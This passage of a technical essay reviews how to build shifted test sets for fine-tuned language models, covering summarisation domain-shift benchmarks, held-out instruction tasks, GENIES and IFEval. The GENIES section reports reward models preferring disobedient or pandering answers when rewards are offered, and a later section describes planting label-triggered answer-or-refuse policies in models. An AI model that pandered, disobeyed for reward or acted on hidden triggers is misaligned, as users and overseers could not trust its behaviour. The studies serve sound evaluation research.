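They then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers directly, without the reference. RLHF and best-of-16 each gained about 3.5 points against SFT between the in-distribution set and AlpacaEval, a difference that did not show up in the generalisation gap. This can happen because a win rate against a reference measures only whether an answer beats the reference. If two models both lose to it on some prompt, they score the same, even if one answer is far better. Running both comparisons costs little and is worth doing.

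The Sequential Instructions result is the study's best evidence that RLHF generalises better than SFT. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift, though they ranked the two test sets by difficulty rather than by a measured distance.

Answer length may account for part of the result. In Dubois and colleagues' models, SFT answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 raised that to 570, and reinforcement learning raised it further. Both their human and their simulated judges preferred longer answers. A longer answer to a three-part request is more likely to cover all three parts, but a judge who likes length would reward it even if it missed one. This bias would also help RLHF on the in-distribution set, so it can explain the smaller gap only if length counts for more when the request has several steps. That seems plausible, and Kirk and colleagues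 did not control for length.

They also did not check GPT-4's judgements against people's on any of the instruction sets, a significant omission given the discrepancy on news. They relied instead on earlier validation of the AlpacaEval judge. Dubois and colleagues, who worked on that kind of evaluation, describe their own test instructions as relatively simple, so GPT-4's reliability on multi-step requests is unknown.

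### What changed along with the text

The design works well for comparing fine-tuning methods because, within each task, the methods use the same pretrained model, the same kind of training data and the same test prompts. If RLHF beats SFT on news, the training method is the likely reason, unless the result comes from judge bias or chance.

It is much less useful for explaining why every method did worse on news, because the topic, genre and reference style all change together. The texts are reports instead of first-person requests for advice, and articles are often longer than any post in the training data. The news references began as bullet points and are longer than the Reddit ones, so a Reddit-trained model's summaries may compare poorly with them simply because they are short.

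Stiennon and colleagues also examined why their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. In 20 of 143 cases, the labellers rated the first three sentences at least 3 points higher on a 7-point scale. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. Ten contained information that was not in the article, so a model could have matched them only by making something up. The models still had lower win rates on news, which suggests either that they had real trouble there or that GPT-4 favoured the references unusually strongly.

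A target-trained model, meaning the same LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on news, would have helped by showing what win rate is attainable on those articles against those references. Stiennon and colleagues had such a model. Without one, a low win rate on news could mean either that the Reddit training transferred badly or that a 7-billion-parameter model rarely beats these references.

The other is to run the LLaMA models on the length and subreddit splits with GPT-4 as the judge. The splits exist, but the team used different models and a different scorer for them, so the tiny gap between subreddits cannot be compared with the gap between Reddit and news. With the same models and judge, a small gap on both splits would have suggested that the genre or the style of the references was the main cause of the drop.

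Sequential Instructions isolates a single change better than the other two main shifts. The same procedure produced its prompts and the in-distribution ones, and text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers for both, so the main deliberate difference is the number of steps. Builders who generate their test prompts can do the same by keeping the prompt generator and the source of reference answers fixed and changing one requirement.

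## Building shifted test sets for summarisation

Researchers can build a shifted test set for summarisation in two ways. They can pair two existing corpora, fine-tuning a model on one and testing it on the other, as Kirk and colleagues did with Reddit posts and news. They can also split a single corpus by a document attribute such as topic, outlet, length or date. Pairing usually changes more properties of the data at once than splitting.

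### The steps

Splitting a dataset requires an attribute that sorts the documents cleanly, which topic labels often fail to do. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Domain Shift in Extractive Text Summarization*, found topic labels in only two of the five most popular summarisation datasets, and those two used different names for the same topic, such as "Dining and Wine" and "Food and Drink". They split by outlet instead, because outlet labels are unambiguous and easy to obtain. Length and date are also unambiguous, but builders must check the date of each document. Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025), in *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, wanted test documents newer than Llama 3, the model they were fine-tuning. Their news summaries are from the last week of 2024, but their legal cases come from a collection published in 2022.

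The next step is filtering, which can remove much of a corpus. *Can one size fit all?* (DeLucia and Dredze, 2025) used Multi-XScience, which pairs the abstracts of several research papers with a related-work section. Many entries had fewer than two usable abstracts, and dropping them left 15,361 of 40,528. *AdaptEval* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) removed copied summaries and extremely long texts, which made up at most 4% of any corpus. Builders should apply the same filters to both sides of the shift and report how much they removed from each.

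The builder then makes the datasets the same size. *DomainSum* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) sampled 10,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test examples from each of its datasets. DeLucia and Dredze did not equalise theirs, and had 44,964 training examples for news but only 201 for Reddit conversations. If their conversation-trained models transfer badly, the cause could be the type of text or the small training set.

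Document and summary lengths should either match on both sides of the shift or be varied deliberately in a separate test set. Technical limits can also change length by accident. Only 1,148 of the 17,517 government reports in AdaptEval's training set fit into the 4,096 tokens that its models could read, so a model fine-tuned on the reports that fit learns from unusually short ones. Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes capped generated summaries at 256 tokens, but their reference summaries average 587 tokens for medical texts and 906 for legal ones, so no model could have matched those averages, however it was trained.

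Finally, the builder checks the references by reading a sample alongside the source documents and by running the automatic scorer on the references themselves. DeLucia and Dredze ran UniEval, a model trained to rate summaries, on human-written references. It gave the news references 0.80 for coherence and the science references 0.43. UniEval was trained on news, so the low score probably reflects the scorer more than the science writing. Without this check, a builder could easily mistake the scorer's weakness for a failure of the summariser.

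### MULTI-SUM and the train-on-each, test-on-all matrix

Wang and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind, MULTI-SUM, by splitting the Newsroom corpus. Newsroom contains articles from 38 publications, with summaries by their own writers and editors. The team trained a separate small model on each of ten publications and tested every model on all ten. The models were extractive, meaning they picked sentences from the article instead of writing new ones.

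If R(i, j) is the ROUGE score of a model trained on outlet i and tested on outlet j, each cell of their matrix is:

V(i, j) = R(i, j) − R(j, j)

This compares a model trained on a different outlet with one trained on the test outlet, using the same articles and references. The table shows four of the ten outlets. Rows are training outlets and columns are test outlets, so the diagonal gives the scores of models tested on the outlet they were trained on.

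| Trained on | Fox News | CNN | Washington Post | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | **48.84** | −1.23 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| CNN | −0.92 | **41.22** | −1.01 | −0.80 |
| Washington Post | −1.92 | −3.03 | **23.01** | −0.01 |
| Guardian | −5.47 | −8.63 | −1.74 | **23.93** |

On CNN articles, the Guardian-trained model scores 32.59, which is 8.63 points less than the CNN-trained model's 41.22. Copying the opening sentences of each article, which requires no model, scores higher than the Guardian-trained model, at 35.56.

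In the other direction, the CNN-trained model loses only 0.80 points on the Guardian, partly because even a model trained on the Guardian does little better than copying the opening of the article. Copying scores 21.66 on the Guardian, 2.27 points below the model trained on it, whereas the same gap on CNN is 5.66 points.

Subtracting R(j, j) matters because references differ in how easy they are to match. The Fox-trained model scores 48.84 on Fox and 22.74 on the Washington Post, a generalisation gap of 26 points. A model trained on the Post itself scores 23.01 on the Post, so training on Fox instead lowers the Post score by only about a quarter of a point.

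All 90 off-diagonal cells in the full matrix are negative, and Wang and colleagues concluded that domain shift is a serious problem for extractive summarisation. The loss depends heavily on the training outlet. Averaged over the other nine outlets, the Fox-trained model loses 0.8 points and the Guardian-trained model loses 3.5. The outlets also had between about 32,000 and 153,000 training articles each, but this difference cannot explain the Guardian-trained model's poor transfer to CNN, since the Guardian had more training articles than CNN.

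A full matrix, in which a model is trained on each corpus and tested on all of them, takes a lot of compute for large models, because ten corpora need ten training runs and a hundred tests. Builders who don't have enough compute for this should still try more than one training corpus.

### DomainSum's three levels

Yuan and Zhang wanted to compare shifts of different kinds, so they built DomainSum with five datasets at each of three levels.

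- Genre: news from CNN/Daily Mail, academic papers, Reddit posts, chat-like dialogues from SAMSum, and how-to guides from WikiHow. Their text names arXiv as the source of the papers, but their tables report PubMed.
- Style: articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Daily News, the New York Times and the Washington Post, all from Newsroom.
- Topic: CNN articles about soccer, crime, family, media and law. A topic model, which groups articles by the words they use, proposed the clusters, and people removed articles that didn't belong.

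The datasets do not fit Yuan and Zhang's description of the levels as nested, with each level's datasets drawn from the first dataset of the level above. The style datasets come from Newsroom, not CNN/Daily Mail. The topic datasets contain 106,857 training articles, more than twice the 43,466 in the CNN dataset they are supposed to come from. Their summaries average 53 to 71 tokens, close to CNN/Daily Mail's 58 and far from the 31 of Newsroom's CNN articles. Yuan and Zhang probably drew the topic datasets from CNN/Daily Mail. If so, comparing the style and topic levels also compares two collections with different conventions for summaries.

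They measured eight characteristics of each dataset. Two are the lengths of the documents and of the summaries, and compression is the first divided by the second. Document diversity and summary diversity are the shares of a text's words and short phrases that are distinct. Coverage is the share of the summary's words and short phrases that also occur in the document, and abstractiveness is the share that do not. Density is higher when the summary copies long unbroken passages:

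density = (1 ÷ summary length) × the sum of the squared lengths of the copied passages

The table gives the lowest and highest dataset average at each level, leaving out density.

| Characteristic | Genre | Style | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document length (tokens) | 127–772 | 577–1,069 | 643–870 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 23–210 | 23–36 | 53–71 |
| Compression | 2.3–18.8 | 20.7–60.1 | 12.1–15.6 |
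| Document diversity | 73–80% | 73–79% | 71–76% |
| Summary diversity | 81–96% | 96–97% | 92–93% |
| Coverage | 28–55% | 47–78% | 48–59% |
| Abstractiveness | 70–91% | 33–74% | 66–78% |

Yuan and Zhang conclude that genres differ most, outlets less and topics least. Topics do differ least on most characteristics, but outlets differ more than genres in coverage and abstractiveness. The order changes again for vocabulary. Any two outlets share over 75% of their 10,000 most frequent words, while most pairs of genres share under 60% and the overlap between topics varies.

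The published density values can't settle this because they don't fit the formula. A summary's density cannot exceed its length, but CNN/Daily Mail is listed with a density of 83.8 and summaries of 58 tokens. Its coverage and abstractiveness should also add up to 100%, but they total 125%. Anyone reusing these values should recompute them first.

The cross-domain results are better evidence for the hierarchy. Yuan and Zhang fine-tuned BART (an older model with well under a billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset per level and tested them on the other four. The scores below combine three versions of ROUGE. The figures in brackets are differences from the same model fine-tuned on the target dataset, as in MULTI-SUM. The last column shows Llama with a plain instruction and no fine-tuning.

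| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BART | Llama | Llama, only prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | PubMed | 19.39 (−1.31) | 21.45 (−2.65) | 21.07 |
| | Reddit | 12.33 (−8.53) | 10.73 (−2.58) | 11.83 |
| | SAMSum | 21.68 (−15.93) | 16.07 (−1.60) | 26.11 |
| | WikiHow | 16.39 (−8.34) | 14.87 (−4.91) | 16.75 |
| CNN | Fox News | 50.63 (−4.42) | 26.77 (−2.43) | 19.95 |
| | NY Daily News | 47.53 (−6.31) | 26.36 (−7.55) | 21.30 |
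| | New York Times | 22.69 (−2.69) | 14.64 (−1.69) | 16.19 |
| | Washington Post | 19.87 (−0.18) | 11.78 (+1.12) | 11.75 |
| Soccer | Crime | 29.78 (−1.67) | 23.73 (−4.45) | 27.95 |
| | Family | 30.05 (−0.40) | 24.22 (−0.13) | 27.80 |
| | Media | 27.20 (−0.36) | 21.18 (−1.93) | 23.28 |
| | Law | 30.15 (−1.35) | 24.58 (−2.81) | 28.48 |

BART's average loss is 8.5 points for genre, 3.4 for style and 0.9 for topic, which is the predicted order. Llama's losses are similar across the three, at 2.9, 2.6 and 2.3. Each average is based on a single training dataset, and MULTI-SUM showed how much that choice can matter. The levels are still a sensible way to organise a benchmark, but a change of outlet may not always be milder than a change of genre.

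### What changes besides the subject

Changing the corpus also changes the summarisation task. Washington Post summaries are about a sixtieth of the length of their articles, while New York Daily News summaries are about a twentieth. Corpora also differ in coverage, the share of summary words copied from the article, which largely determines how high ROUGE can go. When fine-tuned on each outlet's own articles, BART scores 55 on Fox, where coverage is 75%, and 20 on the Post, where it is 47%.

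These properties also depend on how the builder prepared the corpus. PubMed documents average about 3,050 words in AdaptEval but 444 tokens in DomainSum, which apparently uses only each paper's introduction. Two benchmarks that both include PubMed may therefore involve quite different tasks.

The important content may also appear in a different part of the article. Wang and colleagues examined five outlets and found that Fox's summaries draw on the article's first sentence much more often than the other four outlets' summaries do. When they trained one model on all five, it picked the first sentence too often for articles from the other four. Adding a tag that names the outlet reduced the problem.

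The easiest change to overlook is in the style of the reference summaries. DeLucia and Dredze's news and conversation corpora both contain human-written summaries, but the news summaries read like short articles, while the conversation summaries report what "some commenters" think. When summarising one Reddit thread, a news-trained model strung together quotations and a science-trained model inserted citations.

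In an invented example of how this affects a score, a Reddit thread asks whether an old Honda is worth a $900 repair, and the commenters disagree.

- Reference: "Some commenters say the poster should sell the car. Others say the repair is worth the cost."
- Summary A, from a news-trained model: "Reddit users are split over whether an old Honda deserves a $900 repair or a quick sale."
- Summary B, from a conversation-trained model: "Some commenters say the poster should insure the car. Others say the mechanic is overcharging the poster."

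Summary A is accurate and summary B is made up. Both summaries and the reference have 17 words, so the simplest version of ROUGE is the number of shared words divided by 17. A shares only "repair" with the reference and scores 6%, while B shares 13 words and scores 76%. The model had no difficulty with A's subject matter, and A scores lower only because the target references follow a different format.

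DeLucia and Dredze's results show a similar conflict between metrics. PRIMERA, a small model for summarising several documents at once, scored 0.11 on a version of ROUGE when they fine-tuned it on news and tested it on conversations. The conversation-trained version scored 0.21. On UniEval's relevance rating, which compares the whole summary with the reference, the news-trained version scored higher, at 0.82 to 0.73. ROUGE probably exaggerates the damage from the shift here, though UniEval may be biased towards news-like writing.

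A model can get a good ROUGE score without having learned the right style. In AdaptEval, a small model fine-tuned on arXiv papers scored 28.1, and Llama 2 7B with two examples in its prompt scored 20.9. Two experts ranked summaries of 25 papers by how well their vocabulary and style suited science. They put the fine-tuned model first only 16% of the time and generally preferred Llama with the two examples.

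Subtracting R(j, j) does not remove this second shift, because only the target-trained model learned the format from its fine-tuning data. A simple check is to put two examples from the target corpus into the prompt. In DomainSum, two examples raised GPT-4o mini's score from 10.9 to 16.1 on Reddit and from 15.3 to 18.7 on WikiHow, but did not raise it on CNN/Daily Mail. Two examples can't teach a model much about Reddit, but they do show what its summaries look like, so if they recover most of a loss, format was probably the main problem.

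### Do the drops persist in larger models?

Fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters still do worse on unfamiliar corpora, but it is hard to say by how much. Yuan and Zhang take Llama's flatter losses as a sign that it may generalise better than BART. However, the Llama they fine-tuned on the target corpus was a weak baseline, which makes the shifted model look good by comparison. Fine-tuning on SAMSum lowered Llama's score on SAMSum from 26.1 to 17.7, and fine-tuning on the target corpus made it worse than plain prompting on 7 of the 15 datasets. They trained it for 20 passes over the data, compared with 4 for BART, so it may have overfitted.

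Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes trained adapters for Llama-3-8B on 14 corpora. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here under 1% of the model. They tested adapters on 100 new documents from each of four fields (science, medicine, law and news), comparing adapters trained on the same field with adapters trained on other fields. In all four, the best adapter from the same field beat the best option from other fields, by margins ranging from 2.7 ROUGE points in law to 7.8 in science.

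That comparison is not quite fair, because every option from another field was a merge of two or three adapters, and merging tended to hurt performance. When both sides use merged adapters, the best combination from other fields performs better in science, law and news, and worse only in medicine. The experiment therefore can't separate how much the shift hurts performance from how much merging does.

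Experts in each field also compared some of the summaries. They preferred those from other fields' adapters to the untuned Llama's in 2% of cases in science and at most 18% in any field. In DomainSum, prompting Llama also gave higher ROUGE scores than fine-tuning it on another corpus in 8 of the 12 tests. Tests of shift in a fine-tuned summariser should include the untuned model, because fine-tuning on the wrong corpus may be worse than not fine-tuning at all.

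Prompted models show much smaller drops than fine-tuned ones. DeLucia and Dredze gave Llama-3.1-8B one example summary and varied whether it came from news, science or conversation. They scored the output with MoverScore, which measures similarity of meaning to the reference. Changing the source of the example changed the score on any given test corpus by at most 0.02. In contrast, fine-tuning PRIMERA on conversations instead of news lowered its score on news from 0.21 to 0.07.

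The published percentages make Llama look less stable than this because they compare each model's score with its own score on the source domain. When given a news example, Llama scores 0.19 on news and 0.05 on conversations, a reported loss of 72%. Even when given a conversation example, it scores only 0.07 on conversations.

We also can't use these prompting results to judge how well a large model generalises after fine-tuning, because an example in the prompt does not change the model's weights. The largest model that any of these teams fine-tuned had 13 billion parameters, and they tested it only on the domains it was trained on. We still don't know whether much larger models lose as much when fine-tuned on a single corpus.

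## Building shifted test sets for instruction following by holding out tasks and behaviours

A news article published yesterday is clearly a new document, but it is harder to say when an instruction is new. Almost every prompt that users type differs in wording from everything in the fine-tuning data, so judging by wording would make nearly any set of prompts count as shifted, even though most prompts ask for something familiar. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows one reasoning question as it appears in four public instruction collections. The question asks which of two events followed when a terrorist set off a bomb. One collection puts a paragraph of rules before the question, while another gives only the sentence and the two options. The task is the same in all four, so a model fine-tuned on one version has already practised the task in the others.

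A familiar task can also be hidden inside another. A prompt that asks for a reply to a four-page complaint requires the model to work out the complaint's main points first, which is most of what summarising involves. Deleting every prompt that contains the word "summarise" would leave prompts like this in the fine-tuning data.

The two main ways benchmark builders can deal with this are to hold out a whole kind of task or to choose test prompts on which two explanations of what the model learned predict different answers. They can also make narrower changes, such as adding steps, as in Sequential Instructions, or adding constraints that a program can check, as in IFEval and IFBench.

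### Holding out kinds of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced FLAN, the collection that Ouyang and colleagues later compared with InstructGPT. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. They counted a dataset as unseen only if none of the model's training data came from any cluster containing that dataset, so each held-out cluster needed its own training run.

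They judged by hand which clusters were too closely related. When testing natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed the paraphrase cluster from training. They conceded that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

Their prompt templates made the clusters even less distinct. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, and up to three reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset also produced requests to write a film review. A cluster label therefore describes the dataset but not necessarily every prompt made from it. Iyer and colleagues later read through the templates in FLAN and a similar collection and removed those that changed the task.

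Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *Super-NaturalInstructions* from 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They chose 12 types by hand to hold out, covering 154 tasks, and aimed for a mixture of short and long texts and of classification and writing. They then removed every training task built from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test.

Super-NaturalInstructions includes baselines worth reusing. On its 119 English test tasks, the paper's 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 on ROUGE, while a model of the same size trained on those tasks scored 74.3, so not having trained on them lowered the score by about 12 points. On the 35 non-English tasks, GPT-3 scored 51.3, only one point more than the 50.3 achieved by copying the answer from a random example.

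They also found that the format of a prompt can matter as much as the task. A smaller model trained on task definitions scored 45.0 on held-out tasks when the prompt gave only a definition. The same model trained on a single worked example per prompt scored 22.1.

Iyer and colleagues merged eight collections into 1,991 tasks and tested models at three levels: new examples of a task seen in training, new datasets from a category seen in training, and entirely new categories. These levels plausibly rank the shifts by size, but they don't measure distance. To check for leakage, they compared every training task with every test task and flagged pairs in which more than 1% of the test examples shared a run of 13 tokens with the training task. They then read about 14,000 flagged pairs and kept those that only drew on a common source such as Wikipedia.

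### When does a related task count as leakage?

An overlap search finds shared text but not shared skills. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) uses the term leakage only for test items that appear in the training data. Its 309 training tasks include two question sets that require multi-step reasoning, a skill also needed for BIG-Bench Hard, one of its test sets. The paper treats this shared skill as normal for general instruction tuning.

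*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) takes the stricter view that extensive practice at a task can spoil a test of reasoning even if no test item has leaked. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason its way through a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

A training task that helps with a held-out task looks like leakage, but this kind of help is also what people mean by generalisation. Wei and colleagues found that scores on held-out clusters rose as they added more training clusters, except when they added sentiment analysis. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded problems from the Python test MBPP, and its accuracy on HumanEval, another Python test, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. That gain counts as leakage if the held-out task is defined as programming in Python, but not if it is defined as HumanEval alone.

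No search can settle which training tasks count as the same task as a held-out one, so the builder should decide this and write it down before testing. Standard category names are a reasonable start. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses them and acknowledges that grouping tasks by a measured similarity might give different results.

### Why little is left to hold out

Modern instruction datasets cover so many kinds of task that removing one kind takes a lot of work. When Google expanded FLAN in 2022, it removed 44 tasks related to MMLU, a set of exam questions, to keep that one benchmark held out. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* calls such steps "meaningful risk mitigation rather than proof of zero contamination".

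The best recent evidence is Spiesberger and colleagues' search of Olmo 3's training data, which found equivalents of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of competitive programming. Equivalents of MBPP problems appeared in every training dataset they searched, so removing programming from only the supervised fine-tuning data would not have held it out. They also raise a fair objection to their own project, that developers may want to train on every common task. The more of these tasks a developer trains on, the fewer are left for a held-out test.

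The same search found an exception in MuSR, whose long reasoning problems resembled nothing in the post-training data or the sampled 1% of pretraining data. A builder can therefore still find kinds of task that are missing from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data by searching it, but they are likely to be unusual ones that reveal little about everyday requests. The search covered only programming and reasoning tests. Summarising and letter-writing are probably even better represented because users ask for them so often, but this is a guess.

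A builder with access to the fine-tuning data can remove a task from it instead of searching for one it lacks. The builder fine-tunes the same pretrained model twice, once on all the data and once without a task such as translation, and compares the two models on that task. This adds a model trained on the target task to Wei and colleagues' design, and it measures only what the fine-tuning contributed.

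### GENIES: what did the model learn to reward?

A model can score well on a held-out task without having learned to follow instructions. In most preference data, the answer that follows the instruction is also more accurate, more helpful-sounding and more ordinary as text. A reward model that had learned to pick the helpful-sounding answer would therefore also do well on new tasks, as long as the answer that follows the instruction was still the one that sounded more helpful.

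Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built test sets in which such features no longer occur in the same response. One simplified example asks for an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, even though capitals would earn it $100. A reward model compares an answer in ordinary letters, which follows the instruction, with one in capitals, which a person who wanted the money might write.

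The benchmark has 69 pairs of training and test sets in eight categories. Six categories, called "extreme", are meant only to be large shifts. The last two in the table are "probing" shifts, each designed to test whether a model has learned a particular wrong lesson.

| Category | Example of training data | Example of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Quality | Choosing between poor answers | Choosing between good answers |
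| Difficulty | Easy maths | Hard maths |
| Similarity to pretraining text | Python | Python with altered rules |
| Encoding | General instructions | Instructions to answer in Spanish |
| Context | Answering history questions | Writing history questions |
| Unwanted personas | General instructions | Offers of a reward for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | The better answer is always shorter | The better answer is always longer |

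ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the datasets. The main model was LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned into a reward model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The training sets had only around 650 examples.

For each test set they also estimated what the model could achieve if it trained on similar data, which serves as the target-trained score. They call the share of this that the model reaches "elicitation":

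elicitation = accuracy after training on the source data ÷ target-trained accuracy

A reward model trained on Python problems chose the right answer to US history questions 84% of the time, an elicitation of 87%. On its own, this result would suggest that the model had learned to recognise when an answer follows an instruction.

Models trained on the same kinds of data often failed the probing tests. The table gives six of the eight such combinations that Clymer and colleagues published. The "likelier text" column shows the accuracy of always picking the answer to which the untuned LLaMA assigns the higher probability per token. Guessing would score 50%.

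| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Likelier text | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Maths | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Logic questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 37% | 100% |
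| Pattern puzzles | Answers that pander to the user | 94% | 52% | 97% |

The scores of 12% and 13% are the most informative, because a model choosing at random would score about 50%. These models consistently chose the wrong answer, and the target-trained scores rule out a lack of ability as the cause.

### How good is the evidence for personas?

Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models favour "personas that resemble internet text". Across the test sets, LLaMA-30B picked the right answer 66% of the time on average, but it picked the more probable text on 70% of examples, so text probability predicted its choices slightly better than the instruction did. Larger models did better on extreme shifts but not on probing ones.

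They tested one explanation, that the models had learned to use probability itself as a shortcut. If so, a model should rely on probability more when that shortcut had worked better in its training data. The correlation was only 0.2, which counts against this explanation. They suggest instead that fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful manner, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

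The persona finding is also less consistent than the headline claim. They write that models trained on general instructions prefer disobedient answers when $100 is on offer, but their published scores imply about 50% accuracy on that test set, so the model obeyed about half the time. On pandering, the model trained on pattern puzzles scored 94%, while the published scores imply about 42% for the one trained on general instructions. The failure seems to depend on the fine-tuning data as well as on what the model learned in pretraining.

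### Did choosing the hardest shifts exaggerate the failure?

Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of the 69 shifts for the final GENIES benchmark, looking for a diverse set on which models "do not generalize well" after standard fine-tuning. One objection is that a benchmark made of known failures will make any model appear to generalise poorly.

Their scores for the wider set allow a rough check. They report differential elicitation, which is the reward model's accuracy minus that of the likelier-text rule, divided by the target-trained accuracy. They give this figure for random guessing too, so subtracting one from the other cancels the likelier-text rule. If target-trained accuracy is close to 100%, as it usually was, then:

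accuracy ≈ 50% + (score for LoRA − score for guessing)

This gives 50 + (4 + 1), or about 55%, on the 15 selected shifts; 50 + (7 + 24), or about 81%, across all the extreme shifts; and 50 + (9 − 8), or about 51%, across the probing shifts.

The objection is therefore right about the benchmark as a whole, since 55% is well below the 66% average across all the shifts. But it does not explain the results on the probing shifts, where the models did no better than chance even without selection. The best defence of the benchmark is that its purpose is to compare training methods, which requires tests with room for improvement. A few clear counterexamples are also enough to support the claim that models had not reliably learned to follow instructions, so the sample need not be representative.

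The researchers designed every probing shift to expose a suspected weakness. Even with both defences, a developer therefore cannot read a score such as 51% as the rate at which a reward model will go wrong on real requests.

Selecting shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly also distorts the comparison between methods, because it puts LoRA at a disadvantage. On the 15 selected shifts, Mass Mean Shift, which classifies answers using the model's internal activations, scored 12 points to LoRA's 4. Its lead was smaller over all the probing shifts, at 14 to 9, and the two methods tied at 7 over all the extreme shifts.

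The accuracies are old, since they come from LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model. The study also covers only reward models choosing between two answers, and a model that writes its own answers may generalise differently.

### Newer evidence from planted policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied models that write their own answers. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of identical multiple-choice science questions. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, two patterns of behaviour in equal measure. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The resulting model behaves roughly like a mixture:

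π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob would write answer y to prompt x, and w₁ and w₂ are how often Alice and Bob each appear, about half the time at first. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A rewards only correct answers, so it raises Alice's weight towards 1. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect.

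The questions were identical, so neither difficulty nor missing knowledge can explain the drop. The result also held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the team replaced the labels with two datasets, one of reading comprehension and one of science questions.

This is newer evidence that a model can improve on its training tasks while getting worse on other tasks it can do. The researchers planted both behaviours themselves, so it is not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. They call their constructions "deliberately simple and artificial" and present them as an existence proof. GENIES is older but more relevant to ordinary training data, because nobody taught its models to prefer the wrong answers.

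### Which procedure to use

Developers can hold out a type of task to test how a model handles requests unlike those it was trained on. Splitting a particular service's real logs by period or user group will better predict performance on that service.

A score on a held-out task can overstate or understate how well a model generalises. It will be too high if other training prompts already cover the skill, so it helps to list the skills the task requires and search the fine-tuning data for each of them, as well as for the task's name. A low score may only mean that the prompt format is unfamiliar or the task is hard. Testing the model with the training format and comparing it with a model trained on the held-out task will usually show which.

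The builder needs test pairs like those in GENIES to find out what a model learned from its fine-tuning data. The builder first names a rival explanation, such as "choose the shorter answer", and counts how often following it gives the preferred answer in the fine-tuning data. If it does so 95% of the time, the other 5% may already have taught the model the difference between the rival explanation and the intended behaviour. In GENIES, adding 6 test-like examples to a training set of about 650 completely changed the result for most shifts. With answer length, though, the model still chose wrongly when 10% of its training examples contradicted the shortcut.

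Each test prompt should also have a matching version without the conflict. For the barking animal, this would be the same request without the $100 offer. If a model picks the obedient answer 95% of the time without the offer and 50% with it, the offer is the likely cause of the drop. If it scores 50% on both versions, it may be bad at judging capital letters.

The pairs are a valid test only if people agree on which answer is right. One of the 15 GENIES shifts tests whether models can pick which of two comments got more votes on a Reddit debating forum, and a student who checked 23 of these pairs agreed with the official answer on only 14. A reward model that scores badly on this shift has therefore not necessarily learned the wrong thing from its training data.

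## Holding out constraints that a program can check

A program can check whether an answer has at most 30 words, so a test built on word limits avoids most arguments about which answers are right. Novelty is also easier to judge, because a benchmark builder can list every kind of limit in the fine-tuning data and test the model on a kind that isn't there.

Suppose a prompt contains a news article about a bridge closure and asks for a summary of at most 30 words that uses the word "bridge" at least twice. Both requirements are verifiable constraints, meaning that a short program can check them. In Python, the checks are:

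```python
import re

def at_most_words(answer, limit):
    return len(answer.split()) <= limit

def uses_word(answer, word, times):
    words = re.findall(r"\w+", answer.lower())
    return words.count(word) >= times
```

The first function splits the answer at the spaces and counts the pieces. The second converts the answer to lower case, picks out the words and counts those that match. An answer passes if both functions return true. For example, this answer passes, with 22 words and two uses of "bridge": "The Mill Lane bridge will close on 3 March for six weeks of repairs. Buses will use the Station Road bridge instead".

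### How IFEval became an in-distribution test

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of verifiable constraint, such as word limits, required and forbidden words, a fixed number of bullet points, and answers without commas. The team appended one to three random constraints to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical prompts and reword the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

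Each answer gets a strict check and a loose check. The strict check uses the answer as it stands, so an answer fails if the model puts a required closing line in bold. The loose check also tests versions with the asterisks, the first line and the last line removed, in every combination, and passes the answer if any version meets the constraint. This allows an opening such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass an answer that was too long.

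Some constraints are so easy to meet that they test little. One prompt sets a limit of 487 words for answering who built the first artificial ice rink, when a dozen are enough. Benchmark builders can find such cases by running the prompts without their constraints and counting how many answers meet them anyway.

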